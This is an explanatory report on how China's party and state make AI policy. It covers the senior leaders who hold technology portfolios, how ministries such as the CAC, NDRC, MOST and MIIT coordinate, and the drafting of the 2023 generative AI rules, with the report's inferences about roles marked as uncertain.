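# Who speaks for China on AI: officials, ministries and the choice of negotiators

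## How are decisions made in China's party and government?

A government that wants to talk to China about artificial intelligence must first work out which officials to talk to, and their titles do not settle the question. This became a practical problem in May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and the two sides announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan mapped the Chinese agencies that might take part and repeatedly found that the officials best placed to deal with Americans often have little power at home, while powerful officials often lack both the experience and the inclination to deal with foreigners.

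### Party rank and state title

Two hierarchies govern China. One is the Chinese Communist Party, which has about 100 million members, and the other is the state, which includes the cabinet, ministries, courts and legislature. At every level of government, the people who lead state bodies are also senior party officials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Political System in Charts*.

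The party's Central Committee has 205 full members. About two dozen of them form the Politburo, and seven of those form the Politburo Standing Committee, which the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* describes as the country's top decision-making body. Xi ranks above them all as general secretary. The Politburo's size changes with purges and promotions. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reported that General Zhang Shengmin joined in October 2026, after Xi's purges had left the body with no soldiers.

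On the state side, Premier Li Qiang heads the State Council, China's cabinet. Four vice premiers each oversee a group of ministries for him. State councilors rank below them, followed by ministers and then vice ministers, who run parts of a ministry. In the 2025 edition of *China Primer*, Lawrence counted 21 ministries, the central bank, the National Audit Office and three "commissions" that are really ministries, including the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency.

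| State post | Holder in 2026 | Party standing |
|---|---|---|
| President | Xi Jinping | General secretary, head of the Standing Committee |
| Premier | Li Qiang | Standing Committee |
| Vice premier | Ding Xuexiang | Standing Committee |
| Vice premier | He Lifeng, Zhang Guoqing, Liu Guozhong | Politburo |
| State councilor | Wang Xiaohong, Wu Zhenglong, Shen Yiqin | Below the Politburo |
| Minister | One for each ministry | Usually a full member of the Central Committee |

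The four vice premiers hold the same government title but differ in party rank. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *Four Chinese vice premiers endorsed by national legislature* (2023) that the legislature endorsed all four on the same day in March 2023. Only Ding also has one of the seven seats on the party's Standing Committee. He Lifeng is the vice premier whom American officials know best, because he handles economic talks with Washington, but Ding outranks him. China's State Council still listed Ding first in May 2026.

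Party rank matters largely because it brings influence over careers. Tsai (2026), in *Integrated fragmentation and the role of leading small groups in Chinese politics*, describes an official whom the party's personnel department picked for promotion in 2009. A retired leader objected that the official had skipped meetings and ignored orders while serving in a group the leader had headed. Other veterans defended the official, but the promotion still came a year late. The story rests on one interview, whose time and place Tsai does not disclose, but it illustrates why a minister has good reason to please anyone the personnel department is likely to consult.

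Rank does not guarantee obedience, though. After the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, Premier Wen Jiabao led the relief group in person, but senior generals were reportedly slow to cooperate. Wu Yi, a vice premier who never reached the Standing Committee, bullied the agencies responsible for food safety into cooperating for eight months. Tsai attributes the difference to personal prestige, which a group loses when its leader leaves. After Wu retired, her food safety group more or less stopped working.

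Jiang, in *How China's State Council Coordinates Policy*, tried to measure how the rank of a coordinating group's leader affects joint policymaking. For 26 groups that the State Council formed between 2004 and 2015, she counted the policies that agencies issued jointly before and after each group began. She scored rivalry in each field with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, which she used to gauge how far a few agencies dominated the policies issued over the previous five years. Where many agencies competed, joint policies rose more under a Standing Committee member than under a lower-ranking leader. Among the groups with lower-ranking leaders, they rose less where rivalry was high. This is better evidence than anecdote, but the comparison is thin because only four of the 26 groups had a Standing Committee leader, all in fields where many agencies competed.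 Top leaders may also take on problems they already mean to solve.

### Central commissions and their offices

Jiang's groups are examples of the "leading small group", which Chinese leaders form when a problem crosses several ministries. A senior leader chairs each group, and its members are the heads of the agencies concerned. The practice dates from the party's revolutionary years, according to *Xi's Signature Governance Innovation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, and Xi has increased the number of groups and expanded their role.

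Tsai divides a typical group into a leader, member agencies, a lead agency and an office. The leader's seniority signals how much the task matters. The member agencies send their chiefs, and one of them acts as lead agency, setting the agenda and drafting the discussion papers. The office, usually housed in the lead agency, is a standing staff that writes the leader's speeches, gathers information and phones, visits or sends formal notices to anyone who falls behind. Its director can report privately to the leader on how each department is doing, so department heads have reason to fear the director, who may not outrank them.

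A central commission is a leading group of this kind at the top of the party, with higher standing and a mandate to make decisions as well as coordinate. The name dates mostly from 2018, when the CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) turned the leading groups for reform, cyberspace, finance and economics, and foreign affairs into commissions. The plan made them responsible for the overall design of policy in their fields and for making sure it was carried out. It also created commissions for law and auditing, with offices in the Ministry of Justice and the National Audit Office respectively.

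A second reorganisation, in March 2023, took work away from the State Council outright. The *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), replaced a State Council body that had watched over financial stability with a new Central Financial Commission. It also replaced four leading groups with a new Central Science and Technology Commission, and the Ministry of Science and Technology became that commission's office. Asia Society's *Technology* (2024), part of a running guide to Chinese politics, concluded that these changes significantly weakened the State Council in science and technology policy relative to the party apparatus under Xi.

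An agency that houses a commission's office therefore serves both the state and the party. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes rules for the state and also staffs the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. A foreign official who meets its director is meeting both a regulator and the secretary of a party committee.

Tsai gives two reasons to think that decision-making has moved from the Politburo and its Standing Committee to the party's commissions. The first is that the reform commission reviewed 15 documents at its first meeting, on 28 March 2018, while the Politburo reviewed one at its meeting the following month. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because an opening meeting may clear a backlog and a count of documents ignores their importance. The second reason is stronger. Xi had to reckon with six colleagues in the Standing Committee,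 but only two or three of them sit on a commission that he chairs, and they serve there as his deputies.

### Fragmented authoritarianism

Foreign scholars described the problem these commissions are meant to solve long before Xi took office in 2012. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg gave the classic account, which became known as "fragmented authoritarianism", in *Policy Making in China* (1988). In this account, authority below the very peak of the system is split among bodies that often need each other's agreement but cannot compel it. Lieberthal restated the argument in the introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992).

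This happens because every unit in the system has a rank, and units of equal rank cannot give each other binding orders. Ministries and provinces are equals, so a ministry cannot order a province to do anything. If a project needs five ministries, any one of them can hold it up and none can compel the rest. The sponsor must win them over with money or concessions, or take the dispute to someone who outranks all five. If that person is busy or indifferent, the project waits.

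Lieberthal thought the economic reforms of the 1980s had made this worse. Localities and agencies acquired funds outside the central budget, which let them pursue their own preferences. Leaders punished officials less for backing proposals that lost, so officials argued harder. Feasibility studies became fashionable and gave each side material for its case. But Lieberthal did not portray the leadership as helpless, and he noted that officials from rival agencies sometimes formed lasting alliances around a project.

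He also acknowledged that the evidence was narrow. He sorted the system into six clusters (economic agencies, propaganda and education, personnel, civilian security, the military, and the party's territorial committees), but the evidence for the model came overwhelmingly from the economic one. Scholars could interview officials up to about the rank of vice minister, but none had regular access to serving ministers or anyone above them. The narrow evidence matters for AI because the internet regulator and the security ministries are involved in it alongside the economic planners.

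### Does the account still hold under Xi?

Xi set out to end the fragmentation. According to FPRI (2024), a report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, he converted existing institutions into links between the centre and the localities, with support from many local officials who were themselves tired of policy competition and corruption. Perry, in *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping*, a 2024 review of four books, calls the goal "fused authoritarianism", in which a disciplined party loyal to one leader replaces the bargaining agencies. She leaves open how far Xi has achieved it.

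Monique Taylor and Jeremy Garlick think that in foreign policy he largely has. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation*, they propose the term "flexible authoritarianism" for a system in which the leadership sets the goals, and ministries, state companies and the military choose their own means within unwritten limits that everyone understands. Those who overstep the limits lose their posts. The model fits a long campaign such as island-building in the South China Sea quite well. Its weakness is that Taylor and Garlick also hold that apparent inconsistencies are often deliberate attempts to disorient rivals, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the model.

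Dali Yang's book on the first weeks of COVID-19 in Wuhan, one of the four that Perry reviews, argues instead that authority in China is still fragmented. China had built an expensive national system for reporting infectious disease after the SARS epidemic. Local officials seeking promotion did not activate it, and the director of the national disease control centre learned of the outbreak from social media. Yang blames the "underlying fault lines and tensions of fragmented authoritarianism" for the delay. This conclusion carries some weight because Yang had argued 20 years earlier that reform was curing the problem. In the book, Xi complains that officials might do no work at all unless he writes them instructions. Alfred Chan, a biographer more sympathetic to Xi, also concedes that the system "is not monolithic" and that lower levels still evade central policy.

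Tsai takes a view between these positions, borrowing the phrase "integrated fragmentation" from the political scientist Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard. The agencies still have divergent interests, but leading groups and commissions leave them less room to bargain. The drawbacks are that business outside a commission's agenda gets pushed aside, loyalty may count for more than expertise in appointments, and the arrangement depends on Xi's personal prestige, and Tsai doubts that it will outlast him.

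These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they examine different kinds of issues. South China Sea policy has had the top leadership's attention for years, but the cluster of pneumonia cases in December 2019 did not get it until too late. Most likely, centralisation works on issues that senior leaders are watching, and the old habits persist on the rest. For a foreign negotiator, this means that an order from the top will probably pass through the system, but an understanding with one ministry may not reach the others.

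### What outsiders can see

Official statements are the firmest evidence, but they are sparse. The most common kind is the readout, a government's own published summary of a meeting. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) recorded that 162 members and 117 alternates attended the October meeting, but did not name the absentees. NPR reported that the analyst Neil Thomas used those numbers to calculate an attendance rate of 74 percent, the lowest since Mao's time. That rate counts members and alternates together; for full members alone it is 79 percent. The reason for a particular person's absence takes longer to learn. Liu Jianchao, who had run the party's International Department and with it much of the party's foreign contact, dropped out of public view in August 2025. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* noted that official confirmation of an investigation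 came only with the October 2026 meeting, some 14 months later.

Even a published text can support opposite conclusions. On 30 June 2025 the Politburo reviewed rules for the party's central commissions and similar bodies. Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025) said such bodies serve to strengthen centralised leadership, while the South China Morning Post's *New rules to set boundaries for China's top decision-making bodies* (2025) stressed the limits the rules would put on them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations* suggested that either Xi was increasing his control or colleagues were binding him to procedure, and the readout does not show which is right.

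Analysts also infer rank from seating and from the order in which official media list names. The party considers the ranking of agencies inside a leading group too sensitive to publish, but in June 2014 state television broadcast a meeting of the finance and economics group. Tsai used the seating, which alternates left and right outward from Xi, to rank the ministries present. The NDRC's director sat twelfth, behind eleven people of higher personal rank, but first among those seated according to the ministry they ran. Tsai could not rank the central bank this way, because its governor also held a separate post that made him a state leader.

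Guesses based on precedent can also be wrong. Nine months after the party announced its new science and technology commission, it had not named the chair or members. Asia Society's *Technology* (2023) said Xi might lead the commission, as he led other important ones. According to Sheehan, the chair is Ding Xuexiang.

Interviews fill some of the gaps, usually on condition of anonymity. Sheehan, who relies partly on conversations in China, heard that an NDRC vice chair leads a cross-government working group on AI but could not confirm it. He calls parts of his map informed speculation.

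## Which senior leaders are responsible for technology and AI?

No Chinese leader has a job title that covers AI. Six people are mainly responsible for it: Xi Jinping, Premier Li Qiang, two other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, and two vice premiers who sit only on the wider Politburo. Their official titles establish some of their duties. Unnamed officials have described others to journalists or researchers, and some are inferred from the kinds of events a leader regularly attends.

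| Leader | Party rank | Main bodies for technology and AI | Basis | Last public confirmation of post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | First | Reform, economic and military commissions | Official titles | October 2026 |
| Li Qiang | Second | State Council, Central Financial Commission | Official titles | November 2026 |
| Cai Qi | Fifth | Commission above the internet regulator (CAC) | Unnamed officials | June 2026 (as chief of staff) |
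| Ding Xuexiang | Sixth | Central Science and Technology Commission, NDRC | Official title for the first, unnamed sources for the second | October 2026 (as vice premier) |
| He Lifeng | Politburo | Office of the economic commission, finance, trade, US talks | Official title for the US talks, unnamed sources and analysts for the rest | November 2026 |
| Zhang Guoqing | Politburo | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), state companies | Unnamed sources | May 2026 |

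### Xi Jinping and Li Qiang

Xi chairs the Standing Committee's roughly weekly meetings and sets their agenda, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. An AI question that needs a decision at that level therefore has to go through him.

Two of the commissions Xi chairs deal with technology. According to Asia Society's technology chapter, the reform commission has discussed how China evaluates research and how it should concentrate effort on key technologies. The Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, where Li Qiang is Xi's deputy, sets broad economic policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on the AI talks, describes separate teams under the Central Military Commission that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. Xi also chairs that commission, and purges have left only him and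 one general active on it.

Li's duties are the broadest and the vaguest. Asia Society's *What are the Policy Assignments of China's New State Council Leadership?* lists the duties of the premier, the vice premiers and the state councilors, based on information from people familiar with the matter shortly after the government reshuffle of March 2023. Li's entry is simply "leading the overall work of the State Council".

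Much of what outsiders believe about the cabinet's division of labour comes from this list. Its assignments fit the leaders' later public appearances. The analysts themselves predicted that Ding would probably lead the new Central Financial Commission, but the job went to Li.

The State Council issued China's main AI development plans in 2017 and 2025, but Sheehan thinks the bodies above the ministries mostly give direction and approval and leave the details of regulation to others. In his keynote at the World Internet Conference in November 2026, Li urged governments to keep humans in control of intelligent machines and warned against a "digital iron curtain", according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026). A premier would give the keynote at such an event regardless of who managed AI from day to day.

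### Cai Qi

Cai directs the party's General Office, which makes him Xi's chief of staff. He is the first person since the Mao era to hold that job while sitting on the Standing Committee. He is also the most senior member of the party's Secretariat, which gives him influence over ideology and personnel.

Cai's link to AI is the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the party body above the CAC. Xi founded its predecessor in 2014 and chaired it. In March 2024, the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping's chief of staff is China's new internet tsar, sources say* cited three official sources who said Xi had handed the chair to Cai. One of them dated the change to the first half of 2023. The party had not announced the change. Cai was the most senior official at a cybersecurity meeting that commission members attended in July 2023, but Xinhua's report on the meeting did not mention a new chair.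 Sheehan now lists Cai as chair without qualification.

The appointment gives the CAC a short route to Xi. The CAC registers generative AI services and requires security assessments from model developers, and Asia Society's analysts expect warnings about AI from this system to reach the top quickly. They infer this from the organisation chart and give no example of it happening. One of the newspaper's sources in Beijing also said that the commission mostly spreads the party's messages online, which suited Cai because he already oversaw propaganda. The leaders who oversee the CAC may therefore care more about what a chatbot tells Chinese users than about the dangers that worry foreign safety researchers.

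Xi has kept adding to Cai's responsibilities. In June 2026 the government confirmed him as head of the academy that trains senior officials, which operates as one institution with the Central Party School. Reuters' *China's Cai Qi cements spot as Xi confidant* described his combination of posts as a rare concentration of power.

### Ding Xuexiang

Ding is the Standing Committee member most directly responsible for technology. He trained as an engineer and spent 17 years at a materials research institute in Shanghai, where he became director. He was Xi's political secretary when Xi was party secretary of Shanghai in 2007, and later his chief of staff in Beijing. He is now executive vice premier, the most senior of the four vice premiers.

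The public learned of Ding Xuexiang's main technology post without a formal announcement, and perhaps by accident. When the party created the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023, it did not name a chair. The official notice of Ding's appointment as vice premier that month, the State Council's *Ding Xuexiang* (2023), gave his date of birth and party posts but did not mention technology.

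In May, Ding Xuexiang visited displays on AI and chips at a national science week and opened a technology forum in Beijing. The South China Morning Post's *Ding Xuexiang sets fast pace for China's hi-tech drive* inferred from these appearances that he had taken over the field. The newspaper explained that Beijing does not announce how vice premiers divide their work, so outsiders can confirm it only from the events they attend and the speeches they give. It was still unclear who chaired the commission.

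On 25 June 2024, Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancement* (2024) identified Ding Xuexiang as "director of China's central science and technology commission". The article reported his speech to a joint meeting of the national science conference and China's two leading academies, but did not explain the title or say when he was appointed. The commission's leadership had been unknown until then, according to William Zheng's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. Ding may have held the post for as long as 15 months before this became public. He still held it in January 2026, when he opened that year's national science conference, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026).

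Ding's seat on the Standing Committee was new for the job. Liu Yandong, who oversaw science from 2013 to 2018, and Liu He, who did so until March 2023, were both vice premiers outside the committee. Ding can argue for his own programmes in the meeting where the top leaders settle disputes. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024) places his commission at the level of the Standing Committee, with authority to make decisions.

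Alfred Wu, a scholar at the National University of Singapore, concluded in 2023 that technology had become more important to Beijing. This is probably right, but Ding's background may also explain why he was given the technology brief. IGCC's *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* describes him as the only trained engineer on the Standing Committee. That made him the obvious choice among its seven members, and a successor with a different background might not inherit the brief.

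Ding's higher rank also came with more responsibilities. According to Asia Society's list, he oversees economic planning, public finance, taxation, the environment, education, science and intellectual property. AI probably takes up only a fraction of his time.

AI is part of the vice premier's work. In April 2026 he told a conference in Fuzhou that China's AI industry must be able to withstand outside pressure and that the technology must stay under human control, as Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026) reported. In October he launched the National Data Group, a state company that will pool data for AI and other uses, according to a Russian report, *Китай создал государственную компанию для развития ИИ и управления национальными данными* (2026). The same month he discussed AI governance with foreign executives, including Tim Cook, and invited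 them to support the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China is promoting, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

### He Lifeng and Zhang Guoqing

In 2023 He Lifeng took over monetary policy and financial regulation from Liu He, and trade and foreign investment from another departing vice premier, Hu Chunhua. He Lifeng also has an official role in relations with Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), which reports on the call of 6 November 2026, describes him as China's "lead person for China-U.S. economic and trade affairs".

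None of these duties is about AI. He became involved in the subject through the talks with the United States, and by September 2026 he was discussing it together with trade, as CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported.

He Lifeng also draws influence from directing the office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which his cabinet rank does not reflect. Tsai found that directors of such offices can report privately to the commission's chair, in this case Xi, so on paper He can reach Xi without going through Ding or Li.

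Zhang Guoqing oversees the physical side of the industry. His portfolio includes MIIT, state-owned enterprises, market regulation and emergency management. Asia Society's analysts say he influences computing infrastructure, hardware standards and the rules on buying foreign AI chips for state systems. He rose through China's weapons industry. The China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, noted in 2023 that he had looser ties to Xi than Li, Ding or He Lifeng did. His title is official, but his duties are known mainly from the 2023 list.

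### Crossed lines at the NDRC

The NDRC coordinates AI policy among the ministries and is formally in Ding's portfolio. But He Lifeng joined it as a deputy chairman in 2014 and became chairman less than three years later, before he became vice premier. Sheehan describes its present chairman, Zheng Shanjie, as He Lifeng's protégé. The Insider's *Власти Китая признали слабый спрос ключевой проблемой экономики страны* reported that Zheng, still in office, met company executives on 6 November 2026 to discuss the next year's economic policy.

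Ding therefore supervises an agency whose head has close ties to He, a lower-ranking colleague. Sheehan thinks the agency's link to He is probably its most consequential tie to a senior leader, but says he does not know how its ties to different leaders balance out. Asia Society's analysts argue that He's network keeps its influence there despite Ding's formal authority. Neither cites a decision in which He prevailed over Ding, so the claim about He's influence is an inference from officials' careers. The inference is reasonable, because researchers who study Chinese factions regard promotion by a former boss as the strongest sign of a political bond, which is what "protégé" implies.

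Other portfolios also overlap. The Ministry of Finance is in Ding's portfolio, but one of its vice ministers reportedly helped set up the AI dialogue with Bessent, whose usual counterpart is He Lifeng. The National Data Administration, founded in 2023 under the NDRC, took over some of the CAC's powers over data, and its first director came from the CAC. A dispute over data could therefore involve Ding's portfolio as well as Cai's.

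### Did Xi divide the field on purpose?

Asia Society's analysts describe China's AI governance as "fragmented by design". They say Xi balances senior leaders' portfolios and does not let any one chain of command control the whole subject. In 2023, their colleagues similarly suggested that a large economic portfolio for He Lifeng might stop Li Qiang or Ding from becoming too strong, since all three had worked with Xi before, Li in Zhejiang, Ding in Shanghai and He in Fujian.

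The division of Liu He's job is better evidence for this view than the provincial ties. Until March 2023 he oversaw the technology drive, industrial policy and financial regulation, and he had also handled trade talks with the first Trump administration. Xi then gave technology to Ding, industry to Zhang, and finance and the American talks to He Lifeng. Since then, the official who negotiates with Washington has not been in charge of technology.

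A more ordinary explanation is that someone has to do the cabinet's work. Before the appointments, Asia Society's *What To Watch During the Two Sessions* predicted that the executive vice premier would handle the State Council's daily business. Ding inherited planning, finance and taxation from Han Zheng, the previous executive vice premier. The other vice premiers also took over most of their fields from departing officials, and anyone who had run the NDRC for years would have left allies there.

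A technology that affects growth, censorship, defence and trade would fall under several portfolios in almost any government. The same Asia Society briefing that interprets the fragmentation in Beijing as deliberate also finds that no agency in Washington is in charge of frontier AI, so fragmentation alone does not show what Xi intended.

Cai's career also fits poorly with the balancing theory, since Xi has given him many posts. Neil Thomas, an analyst at Asia Society, thought Ding's appointment to the science commission showed that Xi felt more secure than in his first two terms, which would give Xi less reason to play his deputies off against each other. Asia Society also warns against treating groups of officials with shared backgrounds as united factions.

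An ordinary division of labour probably explains most of the arrangement. Deliberate balancing is more plausible where Xi had a free choice, most of all when he left an ally of He Lifeng in charge of an agency that Ding supervises. But these analysts infer his motives from the pattern of appointments, which could have arisen without a plan. Xi is the only person with authority over the whole field.

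### What may change at the 2027 Party Congress

The Central Committee decided in October 2026 to hold the next party congress in the second half of 2027. The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* reported that Xi is widely expected to secure a fourth term there. The congress leads to a new Politburo and Standing Committee, and the cabinet is appointed later. Last time, the congress met in October 2022 and the legislature endorsed the vice premiers the following March. On that timetable, the present vice premiers would keep their government jobs until early 2028, though some might lose their party seats first.

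For about 20 years, Politburo members aged 68 or older stepped down at a congress. Applied strictly at the next congress, that norm would remove He Lifeng, who was born in 1955, and Cai, who was 70 in June 2026. Li Qiang turns 68 in July 2027, which would put him right at the cutoff. Ding will be about 65 and Zhang in his early sixties, so both could stay. But Xi broke the norm in 2022 for himself and several associates, so age doesn't reliably predict whom he will keep. He Lifeng's departure would matter most to the Americans, because he is their main channel to Beijing.

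Purges add to the uncertainty. Chen Gang, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, estimated that the party has expelled about a fifth of the full members of the Central Committee chosen in 2022. The October meeting endorsed 33 expulsions, including that of Ma Xingrui, a former Politburo member.

Ding's future is the most important question for technology policy. If he were promoted, someone else would take over his portfolio, and the party might again take more than a year to reveal who chairs the science commission. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, found no apparent successor to Xi. It named Ding as a figure to watch but reported no conclusive signs that Xi was preparing him for the role.

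## Which ministries make AI policy, and how do they coordinate?

The agencies below the top leaders will go on writing most of China's AI policy, whoever holds the top posts after the 2027 congress. Sheehan places two of them slightly above their peers: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans. Neither can settle a broad question alone, because such questions involve several agencies that are equals or nearly so and have to persuade one another. A rule on chatbots, for example, affects the CAC's control of online content, the software companies that the industry ministry looks after, the cybercrime work of the police and the NDRC's growth targets.

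### What each agency can decide

| Agency | Main decisions on AI | Head | Last public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Binding rules, registration and testing of models | Zhuang Rongwen | Mid-2026 |
| NDRC | Planning, computing infrastructure, the AI Plus plan | Zheng Shanjie | November 2026 |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research strategy and funding | Yin Hejun | Mid-2026 |
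| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses, technical standards | Apparently vacant since Li Lecheng left | November 2026 |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates AI companies most directly. It led the drafting of binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, and later required labels on AI-generated content. It also runs the mandatory registration of models and their testing before release. Information control was a central goal of the 2021, 2022 and 2023 rules, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2023) study. In keeping with that goal, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department.

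Sheehan finds that over the past two years or so, the CAC has begun to look beyond political content to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Two subordinate bodies do much of the technical work. TC260 is the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, and CNCERT is the country's computer emergency response centre.

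The NDRC has more money and wider reach but is less involved with individual models. Before 2023 its main role in AI was building computing capacity through a project called "Eastern Data, Western Compute", and it now does this through an integrated national computing network. It also oversees the National Data Administration, which is responsible for getting companies to share and trade data. Asia Society reports that firms have resisted early attempts to inventory their data, which is unsurprising because the data is worth money to them. The NDRC also houses offices for chip policy.

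MOST used to matter more in AI rule-making than it does now. It probably led the drafting of the 2017 national AI plan, and its expert committee published ethical norms in 2021 that called for AI to stay under human control. After the party made it the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023, it gave up peripheral work such as agricultural technology and concentrated on strategy. People in China have told Sheehan that it is supposed to be "the OSTP of China", after the White House science office, although it also allocates research money. MOST led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews of sensitive research, including AI, but MIIT took the lead on the final regulation in 2025.

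MIIT handles AI in factories and other industries. It co-signs the CAC's regulations, and its subordinate institutes write standards and test and certify products. The best known is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), one of the country's main testing institutes. China National Radio reported that CAICT's former president, Yu Xiaohui, became an MIIT vice minister on 20 September 2026. His specific duties are not public.

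The ministry's change of minister went less smoothly. Li Lecheng left to become party secretary of Anhui province on 23 September, according to *安徽省委选出新一届领导班子* (2026) in Singapore's Zaobao. The legislature formally removed him as minister on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Anhui's party committee re-elected him in October, so this was an ordinary transfer, not a purge. On 27 November a vice minister, Ke Jixin, chaired a ministry-wide meeting on party discipline, and the ministry's notice mentioned no minister. A foreign delegation would probably have had no industry minister to meet that week.

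The two security ministries work mostly on cyber risks. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, regulates companies' network security through its 11th Bureau and increasingly deals with weaknesses in deployed AI. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing related to software vulnerabilities. Both overlap with the CAC, and outsiders can see much less of what they do.

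### How the agencies reach a joint decision

The process usually begins with a lead agency, and for bills that go to the legislature, the choice of agency is public. ADVANT Nctm (2026), a law firm, notes that the Ministry of Public Security is preparing the new road traffic law and the Ministry of Water Resources the new water law. For rules on AI services, the lead has normally been the CAC. The lead agency has an advantage because it writes the draft, and the other agencies have to argue against it.

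The lead agency circulates its draft to every agency whose powers it affects and asks each to comment and countersign. An agency that dislikes a clause can delay its signature until the clause is changed. Kenneth Lieberthal described this kind of bargaining in the 1980s, and Chinese law still encourages it. Under the Legislation Law, when a matter falls within the powers of two or more departments, they must issue the rule together or ask the State Council to make one.

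Outsiders can often comment on drafts too. The CAC gave them about a month for its generative AI draft in 2023. In November 2026, the National Data Administration allowed only ten days for its draft on data for AI, according to Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026).

The agencies that have countersigned may then issue the rule jointly. A joint rule gives companies one text to follow and commits each signatory to it. Signing is also a way for an agency to claim a role in regulating AI. When MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security signed the 2023 rules, The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* described them as wanting such a role.

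When work continues after a joint document is published, the agencies form task forces to staff it. The NDRC appears to run its AI work this way, borrowing staff from local planning offices and other ministries, according to Asia Society. A task force gets around the problem of ministries having equal rank by putting their officials under one chair, at least for as long as the chair has the leadership's backing.

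If the agencies still disagree, the dispute goes up to someone with authority over all of them. Ding Xuexiang oversees both the NDRC and MOST, so he could settle an argument between them. The CAC answers to Cai Qi and MIIT to Zhang Guoqing, and Cai is not in the cabinet, so on paper no one below Xi clearly has the authority to settle a dispute between those two agencies. This is an inference from the leaders' portfolios. Neither Sheehan nor Asia Society's analysts describe an AI dispute that went that far, and officials have good reason to avoid taking a minor disagreement, such as one over watermarks, to Xi.

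### The 2023 generative AI rules

China's first binding regulation on generative AI provides the best public record of this process, because both the CAC's draft and the agreed text are available. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies rushed out their own versions. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a draft in its name alone. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls the draft a makeshift effort to assert control over what the new models produced and to show companies how existing laws applied.

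Seven agencies issued the final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in July. The CAC was listed first, followed by the NDRC, the Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator. The measures took effect on 15 August. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, compares the draft and final versions article by article.

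| Issue | CAC draft, April 2023 | Joint text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services to "the public", with no definition | Leaves out organisations that build or use the technology without offering it to the public in China |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months | Providers must stop it, remove it and report it to the CAC |
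| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Penalties in the text | Suspension, termination, fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension |

The change on training data mattered most to developers. Nobody can ensure that data from a large part of the internet is accurate, so the April wording would have immediately put every developer who trained on it in breach. The July wording requires them only to make an effort to improve accuracy. The exemption for research and internal use also let laboratories experiment, and banks run models for their own staff, without being subject to the measures.

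The joint text also added three articles that read more like industrial policy than regulation. They give development and security equal weight, encourage new uses of AI across industries, and support domestic chips, shared computing resources and public training datasets. Sun and Zeng point out that agencies such as the NDRC, MOST and MIIT, not the CAC, became responsible for promoting the technology.

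But some provisions got tougher. The measures now cover foreign services that people in China can use, and the CAC may ask other agencies to block those services. Users as well as providers must uphold "core socialist values". Sun and Zeng think inspectors can now demand the training data and algorithms themselves, where the draft required only descriptions. The CAC kept the rule it seems to have cared about most, that any service able to sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm. By 4 September, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and won approval to serve the public.

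Sun and Zeng mainly credit the softening of the text to companies and experts who criticised the draft, including Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and research institutes affiliated with MIIT. A second account gives more weight to the ministries that joined between April and July, which are responsible for economic growth. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points to the party's wish to revive the economy after its COVID-19 lockdowns.

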